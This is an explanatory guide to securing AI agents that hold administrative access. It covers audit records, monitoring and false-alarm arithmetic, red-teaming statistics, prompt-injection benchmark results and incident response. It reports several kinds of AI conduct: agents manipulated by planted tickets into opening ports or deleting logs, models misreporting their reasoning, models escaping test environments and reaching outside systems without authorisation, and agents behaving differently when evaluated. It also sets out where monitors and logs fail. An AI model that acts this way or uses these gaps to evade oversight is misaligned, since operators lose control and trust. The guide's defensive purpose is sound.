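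A new version of the model can make the baseline obsolete. *Recursive Governance* (2026) warns that the monitor may then raise false alarms or give false assurance, and proposes suspending the agent until the organisation has revalidated the agent and built a new baseline. The organisation can do this only if it knows that the model has changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that appeared when researchers ran GPT-4o eight times in May 2026 and vanished in eight identical runs in June. The researchers had requested the same dated version both times and attribute the difference to an unannounced update.

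Smaller changes are harder to interpret. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a model wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The difference could have been chance, because a model's output varies from run to run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which unchanged versions of OpenAI models gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked the same questions again. Repeating a fixed set of harmless jobs every day would help an organisation tell a real change from ordinary variation.

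A baseline can also be wrong from the start. If an attacker's text is already in the agent's memory when the monitor begins learning, the monitor will treat the attacker's actions as normal.

Even an accurate baseline cannot show whether an action was authorised. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of agents that employees run without their company's approval, compares an agent with an ordinary program that ran the same script and made the same pattern of connections. Any rule based only on behaviour had to flag both or neither. Similarly, opening a port looks the same whether an engineer or a planted support ticket prompted it.

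### What to record

To tell those two cases apart, an investigator needs to know how the action came about. In the earlier example, where text in a support ticket led an agent to open a port, a useful record would contain the following:

| What to record | Example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | An employee who asked for a summary of one ticket | Whether anyone with authority asked for the change |
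| Inputs and their origin | The ticket's text, written by an outsider | Whose words could have influenced the agent |
| Tool call | Open port 8080 on the web server, at 14:02 | Exactly what the agent tried to do |
| Permission decision | Allowed by a general firewall rule, with no approval required | Which control let it through |
| Effect | The firewall's settings before and after | What actually changed |

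An ordinary audit log might show only that the operations agent opened port 8080 and had permission to do so. That entry is accurate and looks legitimate. A fuller record would also show that the employee never asked the agent to open a port and that the agent's context contained text from an outsider.

The record of an action's effect should come from the firewall itself, because a tool may report success without having done what the agent asked. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that tools may operate outside the agent's monitoring boundary.

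Recording approvals and times also prevents false alarms. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which researchers applied general safety rules to recorded agent runs. The rules caught most attacks but flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs did not show when actions happened or whether anyone had approved them. The log should also show how many times the agent has used each approval, since an agent that retries a job after a crash may repeat an approved action.

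An agent can cause harm without making a tool call. For example, a manipulated agent in a security operations centre might ignore an intrusion. A monitor can detect this only if it has a list of what the agent was supposed to do, and even then it may miss many omissions. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, general-purpose models detected at most 49% of the duties that agents had left undone.

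### Linking records without storing everything

Agents read far more text than they act on, and copying all of it into the audit log would take a lot of storage. Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping small, linked records instead. The software around the model creates a record whenever content moves, for example when a tool result enters the context, the agent saves a memory, or the agent acts.

Each piece of content gets an identifier, a label for its origin and trustworthiness, and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does. The record of each action lists the identifiers of the inputs behind it, so an investigator can start from the open port and work back through the agent's memory or summaries to the ticket. The full text stays in a separate, restricted store, and each record contains a pointer to it.

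Records in Shah and Kathrotia's test system averaged 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte per 1,000 transfers. Records of actions were larger, at 711 bytes, so 100,000 actions a day would need about 71 MB, plus the records of other transfers. Agents that work through a screen need much more storage. Their screenshots have to be archived, because an investigator can't recreate them once the page has changed, and the screenshots from 1,000 transfers take up hundreds of megabytes or more.

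The organisation still has to decide how long to keep the full text. A hash can confirm that a copy is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct a deleted ticket from it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping any text that contributed to an agent's memory for as long as the memory exists.

Logs need to include summaries of the agent's context because a summary can omit the operator's rules. In one test, software that shortened an agent's context kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. If an agent opens a port despite a ban, an investigator may need to check whether the ban was still in the agent's context at the time.

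Shah and Kathrotia tested their design on 240 runs, half of which contained a fault they had introduced. The full records identified the step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. Removing the links between inputs and outputs from the full records lowered the figure to 48.3%. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, so an organisation should expect lower accuracy in real incidents. Many organisations still struggle to retrace what their agents did. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its figure from a report by Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products.

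### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

If the agent can edit its own log, an attacker who controls the agent can remove the evidence. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each record's hash covers both its own contents and the previous record's hash:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is record i, hᵢ is its hash, and H is the hash function. If someone changes record 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the one built into record 41.

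Someone who can rewrite a whole hash-chained log can alter a record and recompute every later hash, or delete the most recent records and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. The log therefore needs to be in a store that the agent cannot write to, with the latest hash copied elsewhere at regular intervals. An AI administrator must also have no control over the log server, the server's backups or the accounts that manage them.

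A protected log can still be incomplete. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that an attacker might steer the agent through a route that nobody logs, or flood the system with events. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. For example, if the firewall's log shows a change with no matching tool call, the agent or someone else has used an unrecorded route. A sudden gap in the records should also raise an alert.

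### Why the agent's explanation is not enough

Many agents write out their reasoning. Shah and Kathrotia warn that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so they take their records from the surrounding software rather than relying on the agent's own explanation.

An agent's explanation of its actions can be wrong even if the model is not hiding anything. When Pasquini and colleagues misled agents, an analyst who read only the agents' reasoning would have found a careful argument for a harmful repair.

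An agent's explanation of its actions is still useful as a lead. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. If an agent describes a routine update and then changes a firewall, someone should investigate. A matching description doesn't clear the agent, because an attacker may have supplied the reason for both the description and the action.

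### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, and five of them are malicious. A monitor catches 90% of malicious actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it produces

5 × 0.90 = 4.5 real alerts

99,995 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

Only about one alert in 223 is real, even though the monitor sounds accurate. Judging a test by its accuracy without considering how rare its target is is known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is therefore the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, wrote that it was still unclear how low that rate has to be.

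The share of alerts that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of actions that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Raising d from 90% to 100% would add only half a real alert a day. For half of all alerts to be real, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0045%, or one false alarm for every 22,000 harmless actions.

*Detecting Shadow AI* estimates that a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes. At five minutes each, 1,000 false alarms a day would take 83 hours, full-time work for more than ten analysts. The workload also grows with the size of the organisation. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger, the baselines' false alarms rose from 318 to 2,700 a day.

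The company can reduce false alerts by monitoring only actions that change something important. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 actions do, including all five malicious ones. The same monitor would then raise about 20 false alerts and 4.5 real ones, so nearly one in five alerts would be real. However, it would miss an agent that only reads data on an attacker's behalf.

A language model could also screen the alerts before analysts see them. In Canale's simulation, models dismissed 90% of the false alerts they saw, but also 31–44% of the attacks. If those rates applied here, analysts would receive about 100 false alerts and around three real ones. The models dismissed more attacks when fields that attackers could write to contained cover stories.

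Canale got better results when fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and a model sorted the rest. The complete system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alerts a day. However, it found only 17% of attacks of the kinds Canale had left out of tuning, so an organisation should not assume it would catch a new kind of attack.

### Measured rates for monitoring agents

Canale's simulation covered people and ordinary software. Other researchers have tested monitors on recorded agent runs. For example, in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained classifiers on runs already labelled as harmless or attacked.

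| Monitor and test | Attacks or faults detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Skynet, all abnormal runs | 89.4% | 0.89% |
| Skynet, indirect prompt injection only | 74.0% | 0.89% |
| Zavrak's XGBoost classifier, RAS-Eval benchmark | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Zavrak's XGBoost classifier, ATBench benchmark | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Shah and Kathrotia, log of tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| Shah and Kathrotia, full linked records | 98.3% | 0% |

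These monitors all judged whole runs, so their rates do not apply directly to single actions. If the company's 100,000 actions came from 5,000 runs of 20 actions each, Skynet's rate would produce about 45 false alerts a day, which is manageable. But the monitor would still miss about a quarter of indirect prompt injections, the attack that matters most here. Zhang and colleagues explain that runs with these injections closely resemble harmless ones.

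Skynet's results may also be too favourable. Its harmless and abnormal runs came from different collections, so the software may partly have learned to tell the collections apart. On ATBench, it caught 82.7% of unsafe runs while flagging 0.89% of harmless runs from elsewhere. Zavrak used ATBench's own harmless runs and got much worse results. The two methods differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that Skynet's results are inflated, but buyers should ask for a false-alarm rate measured on their own agents.

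Zavrak also found that the choice of test tasks can make a monitor look much better than it is. One monitor used only basic facts about each tool call, such as the tool's name and the length of the reply. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.90 on a test that included tasks from its training and 0.64 on one that didn't. Monitors given the contents of the calls scored about 0.9 or higher on new tasks. A log without those contents is therefore a poor basis for detection.

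Even with access to the contents, one monitor caught only 37% of attacks that changed nothing except the details the agent gave to a tool. The sample was small (57 runs), but the result is worrying for an AI administrator, which can do serious damage by running an otherwise correct command on the wrong server.

The two zeros in the table come from only 120 harmless runs. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 2.5% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. At 5,000 runs a day, it would raise 125 false alerts daily.

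### How quickly organisations respond

The security company Trellix surveyed 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. The officers reported that, on average, detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours and responding takes another eight (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*). These self-reported figures cover insider incidents of every kind, including employees' mistakes, and do not measure how long a manipulated agent goes unnoticed.

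Trellix sells security products, and its security chief used the survey's findings to argue for a SOC built around AI agents. Respondents at 95% of the companies linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the past year, but this figure counts any link, however minor. Respondents at companies that had incidents attributed an average of 28% of them to AI or autonomous systems and the rest to people.

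Privacy, legal and compliance restrictions were the most common barrier to detection, named by 46% of respondents. These restrictions could also affect agent records, since the tickets and emails that an agent reads often contain personal data.

If seven hours were typical for agents, those in the earlier example would take about 29,000 actions before anyone noticed a problem. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends letting unusual behaviour trigger an automatic pause or a cut in permissions. But with 1,000 false alerts a day, the company would pause an agent about every 86 seconds. It should reserve automatic pauses for events that almost never have an innocent explanation, such as an agent trying to change its own log settings.

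## Testing whether an agent can be trusted with the access

Monitoring can catch a manipulated agent only after it has acted. Before granting an agent administrative access, an organisation can attack it and see how it responds. The organisation has to choose the right kind of test, because a supplier may offer a certificate or score that doesn't show whether the agent can be trusted with that access.

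### Penetration tests, audits and red teaming

In a penetration test, authorised testers try to break into an organisation's systems. A compliance audit compares the organisation's controls with a written standard. Red teaming is an authorised attempt to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. In a model red-team exercise, testers try to make the model do something it should refuse.

| Check | What it examines | What a pass means | What it can miss |
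|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Networks, software and accounts within an agreed scope | The testers found no way in during the time they had | Harm done through the agent's legitimate permissions |
| Compliance audit | Policies, records and the existence of controls | The organisation met the written requirements at the time | Attacks that the requirements do not mention |
| Model red-team exercise | The model's responses to hostile input | The model resisted the attacks the testers tried | The organisation's own tools, permissions and policy gate |

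The update agent that deleted firewall logs could pass a penetration test, an audit and a red-team exercise without anyone discovering that an employee with no IT privileges can get the logs deleted by asking. Penetration testers might find no flaw in the server it runs on. An auditor would see an approved account, an access policy and working logs, and a red team might confirm that the model refuses to write malware. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends penetration tests and red-team exercises that specifically target agentic behaviour. To test this agent that way, testers would log in as an employee without IT privileges and ask it to delete the logs.

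### Testing the whole deployment

The same model can be robust in one deployment and weak in another, so a good test result in one may not warn a buyer about the other. VentureBeat reported such a difference for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and has since replaced. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced the 78.6% to 57.1%.

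A deployment may use a model that the buyer did not choose. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, safety classifiers can redirect a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one benchmark, this happened in about half of the coding runs. The classifiers screen for content about hacking and biology, so an agent that investigates intrusions might trigger them often. Redirecting requests made no clear difference to robustness in that benchmark, but testers should find out which model handles the agent's requests.

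Testing a model alone can overstate the danger, because a gate might block the harmful action. It can also understate the danger, because a model may open a port for an attacker without breaking any rule it was trained to follow. Testers should therefore judge the result by what changed in the connected systems, whatever the model wrote. They need a copy of the deployment with the same instructions, memory, tools, permissions and gate. If people approve some actions, the test should include those people and a realistic number of requests, because reviewers tend to miss more harmful requests as a session goes on.

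The copy must have no production credentials and no route to live systems. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in the test environment and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but an agent with administrative tools could do more damage if it escaped the test environment.

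### A test procedure

The steps below use the earlier example of an agent that looks after a public website and can install software and edit firewall rules.

1. Write a threat model that states who might attack, which inputs they can write to, what they know about the defences and how many attempts they can make. For this agent, one attacker is a stranger who can submit the login form thousands of times a day.
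2. List the forbidden outcomes as facts that software can check afterwards, such as "the database is running an old version" or "port 8080 is open". Include failures to act, such as an intrusion that the agent never reported.
3. Run the agent's normal tasks without an attacker. Record how many it completes and how often it causes a forbidden outcome on its own.
4. Run a fixed set of known attacks during the same tasks.
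5. Have skilled attackers, human or automated, try to cause the forbidden outcomes. Tell them how the defences work and show them the result of each attempt, so that they can adapt.
6. Repeat every test, because the same input can lead to different actions on different runs.
7. Test again after any change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions.

The third step matters because an agent that refuses every request would pass every security test. It also measures how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes, a figure missing from Lee and colleagues' nuclear control room study.

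Fixed attacks are easy to rerun and useful for comparing successive versions of a deployment, but they are poor evidence of safety. The agents that Pasquini and colleagues tested resisted every standard injection, yet were fooled by a false diagnosis written for the task.

The Australian Signals Directorate advises testing an agent beyond typical conditions by varying its autonomy, its tools and the presence of other agents. It also advises sampling several responses to the same prompt to bring out the full range of the agent's behaviour. It suggests finding forbidden outcomes with System Theoretic Process Analysis, an engineering method for identifying hazards in the interactions between components. For example, a reader agent and an actuator agent might each pass when tested alone but cause harm when one sends the other a false report.

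Retesting can become a regular expense. In 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a safety report on a new model, on 3 September, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* on 7 October, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November. A company that moved to the newest model each time would have needed three rounds of testing in eleven weeks. It could automate the fixed attacks and the normal tasks. Testing with adaptive attackers costs more, but skipping it after a change of permissions would be a mistake, because passing when it could only read tickets doesn't show that an agent is safe once it can also open ports.

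### Small failure rates and many attempts

Suppose each attack has a 0.5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the success rate per attempt. For 200 attempts,

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. Two hundred attempts is a small number for someone who can write to a public log.

A test with no successful attacks does not establish that the rate is zero either. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the upper limit at 95% confidence by asking which rate would produce such a clean result only 5% of the time. For 300 trials,

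(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

An agent that resisted all 300 jailbreak attempts in a test could still have a true failure rate near 1%. At that rate, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed 87% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that 200 attempts have less than a 5% chance of success, testers would need about 11,700 trials without a single failure. Software could run that many trials, which is probably more than a human red team could manage.

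The trials also have to be independent. Thirty repeats of each of ten attacks make 300 runs, but if each attack either always works or never works, the testers really have only ten trials, and the upper limit is 26% instead of 1%. A test plan needs repeats to show how much the agent's behaviour varies, and new attacks and situations to show how widely the result applies.

### Attackers who adapt

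An adaptive attacker uses each failure to plan the next attempt. The chance of success can therefore rise during the attack, in which case the formula underestimates the danger because it assumes a constant p. Xia's meter-based gate for electricity grids, for example, stopped nearly all unsafe requests until Xia tailored the attacks to it. Repeating the original attacks would not have revealed this weakness. Once an attempt works, the attacker can also reuse it, perhaps against every other company that runs the same agent.

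The formula can also overestimate the danger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how an older Anthropic model performed on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan.

| Attempts | Measured success | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

One likely explanation is that the model was easy to manipulate in some situations and hard in others. If an attack always worked in 5% of situations and never in the rest, the success rate would be 5% after one attempt and still 5% after a hundred. An operator should measure the success rate after different numbers of attempts instead of extrapolating from a single measurement. A better attacker might also have broken some of the remaining 37% of cases in the last row, so that figure isn't proof of safety.

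Automated attackers make this kind of test more affordable. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained through self-play to find weaknesses in its other models, because existing red-teaming methods could not keep up. OpenAI uses these findings to make new models more robust. Buyers should still want a different attacker for their own test, because a model may have learned to resist the kinds of attacks GPT-Red uses without becoming equally resistant to other attacks.

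### Results for current models

The most detailed recent figures are for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. They come from a benchmark of indirect prompt injection that Gray Swan developed with AI companies and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its 37 scenarios cover coding, tool use and control of a graphical interface. The attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as destroying data or compromising a system. Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models.

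| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

All three models had Anthropic's standard classifiers switched on, including the handover to older models, but no safeguards specific to prompt injection. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others fell between 24% and 53%. Anthropic believes Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may add safeguards of their own.

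The result for Fable 5.1 is impressive, but it is based on only five successful attacks in about 7,100 runs, so the true rate on this benchmark could easily be double. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model controlled a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. This is another reason to give an AI administrator named tools instead of a screen and mouse, where an organisation has a choice.

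Fable 5.1 also faced attacks that people had written for other models. Anthropic explains that models score worse when competitors have targeted them directly, so it leaves those models out to keep the comparison fair. The published rate therefore applies to an attacker who reuses a good collection of old attacks without adapting them. A company that attackers target specifically should expect a worse rate.

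Small changes to a benchmark can greatly change its results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* put the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 within 15 attempts at 2.0%, less than half the 4.8% that Anthropic reported in September. Between the two figures, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, and Gray Swan had begun testing with the handover to older models. The article's title refers to a separate test, where attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent meets, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 2.3%.

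Attack success rates are also hard to interpret unless readers know whether they are shares of attempts or of scenarios. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. With the newest safeguards, 1.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.0% for the model alone. These are shares of all the attacks the model encountered, so they do not give the chance that an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once. For coding, Digital Applied (2026) reports a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Fable 5, with 200 attempts per scenario, and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is a share of scenarios, the attacker almost never succeeded, but if it is a share of attempts, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time.

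*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The second score matters more for an agent that reads logs and tickets, and it means the model failed about one test in 35. A single score like this can't be compared with Gray Swan's figures for 10 or 15 attempts. Before relying on it, a buyer should ask OpenAI how many attempts each attacker had and which safeguards were on.

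The security company PromptArmor says its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one it knows of in which any attack has succeeded against Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon. *FrontierBreach* uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and its attackers aim for outcomes including data theft and unauthorised changes to systems. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but if its claim is correct, a buyer could have seen a perfect score on every other test and wrongly concluded that the model was immune.

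Newer and cheaper models need their own test results. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that the small Claude Haiku 5.5 has also improved. Haiku is designed for fast, repetitive work, so a company might well choose it to sort alerts, and would then need Haiku's score rather than Fable's. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews a new system card, which has its own section on prompt injection, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

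Resistance to injection is also different from refusing a malicious user. In tests without Anthropic's production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic compared. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. The Gray Swan figures do not measure that weakness, which would help the employee who asked the update agent to delete logs.

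Older benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest. AgentDojo dates from 2024, and developers have had two years to train models and design defences with its tasks in mind. OpenAI says its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning they score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer distinguish between models. A high score on AgentDojo is therefore no longer a reason to grant an agent access, though a low score would still be a warning.

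### Checking what the tests cover

A low attack success rate is weak evidence of safety if the tests left out the attacks that work. *SoK* calculates that there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens, so any test can only sample them. PIAtlas provides a way to check what the sample contains by sorting injected text into six classes according to how it gets a model to follow it, regardless of topic.

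The researchers collected 444,498 distinct attack instructions from 20 public datasets and classified thousands of them. They found that widely used agent benchmarks test only part of the range of attack mechanisms. In LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people could adapt their attacks, entrants favoured the mechanisms that those benchmarks undersample. A model can therefore score well on the benchmarks without being tested much against the attacks a determined person would choose.

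An organisation can classify its own test attacks in the same way and look for empty classes. PIAtlas deliberately leaves out how the text reaches the model and what the attacker wants, so testers have to add those from their inventory of inputs and their list of forbidden outcomes. With six classes, five inputs and four forbidden outcomes, there would be

6 × 5 × 4 = 120

combinations. Three hundred trials spread evenly across them would give two or three each, which is enough to reveal a glaring weakness but far too few to estimate a rate for any one combination. Testers should concentrate on the inputs that strangers can write to and the outcomes that staff cannot undo.

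Having tests for every class would still not prove that the tests were complete. The researchers call the coverage of their six classes a hypothesis, and the classes include only text that overrides a trusted instruction. A planted fault report that contains false information but doesn't override an instruction might not fit any class, although it is one of the main threats to an agent that repairs systems.

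### Whether reliable validation is possible

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Test results may change with minor changes in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, which would make even a realistic test misleading if the agent recognised it.

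The published figures support much of this. Opus 5's rate more than doubled between two versions of a report, and Fable 5.1's ranged from 0.0% to 4.1% depending on how it acted. None of the tests above used a particular company's firewall, tickets and permissions. It is fair to call it "nearly impossible" to judge whether a model will resist manipulation in a new deployment.

Testers can check the software around the model without guessing what an attacker might write. They can replace the model with a simple program that sends forbidden actions straight to the gate that allows or refuses them, as Xia did, and try every action through every known route. If the gate refuses to delete audit records when the program asks, it will also refuse a manipulated model that sends the same request under the same conditions. The test can still miss a route that nobody listed or a harmful action that the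 rules allow.

A single successful attack during testing can prove that an agent is unsafe. The agencies recommend red teaming and advise organisations to start by giving an agent limited access, then use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw it.

How low an attack's success rate must be depends on how much harm a successful attack could do. Suppose adaptive attackers got the website agent to block a harmless address in fewer than 1% of attempts. An operator might accept that, because the block expires after an hour. The same rate would not justify letting the agent delete audit records, because one success in 200 attempts could destroy the evidence of the other 199.

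## Containing a manipulated agent and restoring service

No test can rule out manipulation, so an organisation also needs a plan for responding to it. Most security teams already have one for a compromised employee account. They disable the login, check what the intruder did with it, reset the password and return the account to its owner. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argues in an abstract published by NIST (2026) that each phase of incident response needs rethinking when the target is an autonomous agent.

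Giving a manipulated agent new credentials may not stop the harm, because the agent may read the same planted text and act on it again. This differs from a stolen password, where changing the password locks out the thief.

### Stopping new actions

Suppose a manipulated agent is making 30 changes a minute to a company's servers. Staff withdraw its access, but its current credential lasts another 15 minutes, and the servers accept any unexpired credential without checking with the issuer. In that time the agent can make

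30 × 15 = 450

more changes. If an engineer needs two minutes to check and reverse each one, the repair takes 15 hours.

Responders should therefore block the agent's actions before they deal with its credentials. A policy gate that checks every action can refuse all further changes as soon as someone adds a rule against the agent. Without a gate, staff can suspend the program that runs the agent's tools or cut its network connection. Credentials that expired after five minutes would reduce the 450 changes to 150, and servers that rechecked authorisation for each request would remove the wait for credentials to expire.

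Stopping the agent doesn't cancel work it has already handed to other systems. A deployment service may keep installing a package on 200 servers after the agent that requested it has stopped, and sub-agents may keep running too. Responders also need to cancel queued jobs and scheduled tasks. In a plant, conventional controls or a person first need to take over any process the agent has left half finished.

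Someone must also have the authority to take these steps outside working hours. In *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, Eddy (2026) reports that CISA has urged tighter access controls and advance authorisation. CISA was writing about intruders who use their own agents, but a company can apply the same idea by giving its duty engineer written authority to stop an agent without calling a meeting. Saul (2026) recommends preparing a decision tree that shows what the team can isolate without breaking production, and the consequences of doing nothing.

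Software can stop some agents before a person can respond. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Escape attempts are a good trigger because they are rare in ordinary work. A harmful repair based on a false diagnosis looks much more like normal work, so an automatic stop is more likely to miss it.

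### Revoking access and saving evidence

Disabling an employee's account usually removes most of their access, but an agent may hold its own keys, tokens that several users have delegated to it, and tokens it has passed to sub-agents. Saul tells organisations to catalogue all of these before an incident, along with service accounts and the trust relationships between services. Responders also have to look for passwords the agent read in files and accounts it created, since revoking its official credentials affects neither.

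Shutting down the agent can destroy evidence, because the text in its context window may exist only in the running program. Investigators can ask a deceived employee a week later what the caller said, but an agent restarted without that text can't recall it. They therefore need to save the context and memory, along with the exact model version, instructions and tool settings, before anyone deletes or restarts anything. This is another reason to block the agent's actions first and leave the program running, if that is safe.

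The organisation's protected audit records should supply the rest, including the requester and the origin of each input.

### Finding affected systems

Investigators should trace the agent's actions to find systems that need repair. They should also search separately for the planted text, because other agents may have read the same log entry or ticket but not yet acted on it. Security teams similarly look for everyone who received a phishing email, but an agent can also pick up the text from a shared runbook or another agent's summary.

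A search that follows only the first clue may be too narrow. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's scan of about 141,000 transcripts of security evaluations, which found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set in August 2026, about seven months after it happened.

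Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan selected the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A company could search its agents' records the same way, starting with the planted text and the account or address it came from. A model reviewing those records will also read the planted text, so it should have no tools, and a person should check some of the records it dismisses.

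### Removing planted text and restoring systems

Staff should remove the planted text before they restart the agent. The text may survive in the original ticket or log and in anything the agent derived from that source, such as a memory, a summary or an updated runbook. Investigators still need the original, so the organisation should move it to a restricted store or mask it when the agent reads the log.

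Restoring the agent's memory from a backup only helps if the backup predates the agent's first contact with the text that manipulated it. If a planted ticket arrived on 1 March and the agent misbehaved on 20 March, a backup from 19 March may already contain a memory based on the ticket. Restoring an older backup also erases any useful notes the agent has made since that backup.

Staff face a similar choice when repairing the other systems. They can return every server to an earlier state, but that would also undo changes they made in the meantime and any legitimate repairs among the 450 extra changes. Reversing only the harmful changes avoids this but requires a decision on each one. If the agent had full control of a machine, the record of its changes may be incomplete, so rebuilding the machine from a trusted copy is safer.

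The agent's usual work has to continue during containment and recovery. If the agent normally sorts alerts for a security operations centre, analysts will have to sort them by hand, and a backlog may build up. An attacker might manipulate the agent mainly to create that backlog.

### Deciding whether to resume

An employee can usually return to work with a new password and a clean computer, but a manipulated agent still has the weakness that the attacker exploited. Before restoring the agent to service, the organisation has to make a further change, such as masking the input, removing a permission, requiring approval for certain actions or limiting the agent to read-only access.

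Testers should then test a copy of the repaired deployment with the original planted text and reworded versions of it. A few failed attacks are only weak evidence that the repair works, so testers should also have a simple program request the forbidden action and confirm that the gate refuses it.

The team that runs the agent may be under pressure to switch it back on, so they should not decide alone. US agencies want executives to hear about the risks and then be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

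### The October 2026 practices

That advice comes from NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices. The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would say AI. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but it states that the practices may also apply to those that deploy such agents.

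The practices cover five stages. An organisation first prepares its technical controls and staff. It then monitors its agents and protects the monitors. During an incident, it collects evidence and shuts down the unwanted activity. It checks and strengthens containment before letting agents resume. Finally, it coordinates with affected parties, notifies the government and shares information publicly.

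Several of the preparations that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend suit an AI administrator well. They include a written policy that sets out the intended response to defined scenarios, software to enforce that policy, and mechanisms that can quickly block or terminate an agent. The agencies also recommend drills, severity scores, and a channel through which outsiders can report an incident. The reporting channel takes little effort to set up and is easy to overlook, but an outsider may be the first to notice what an agent has done.

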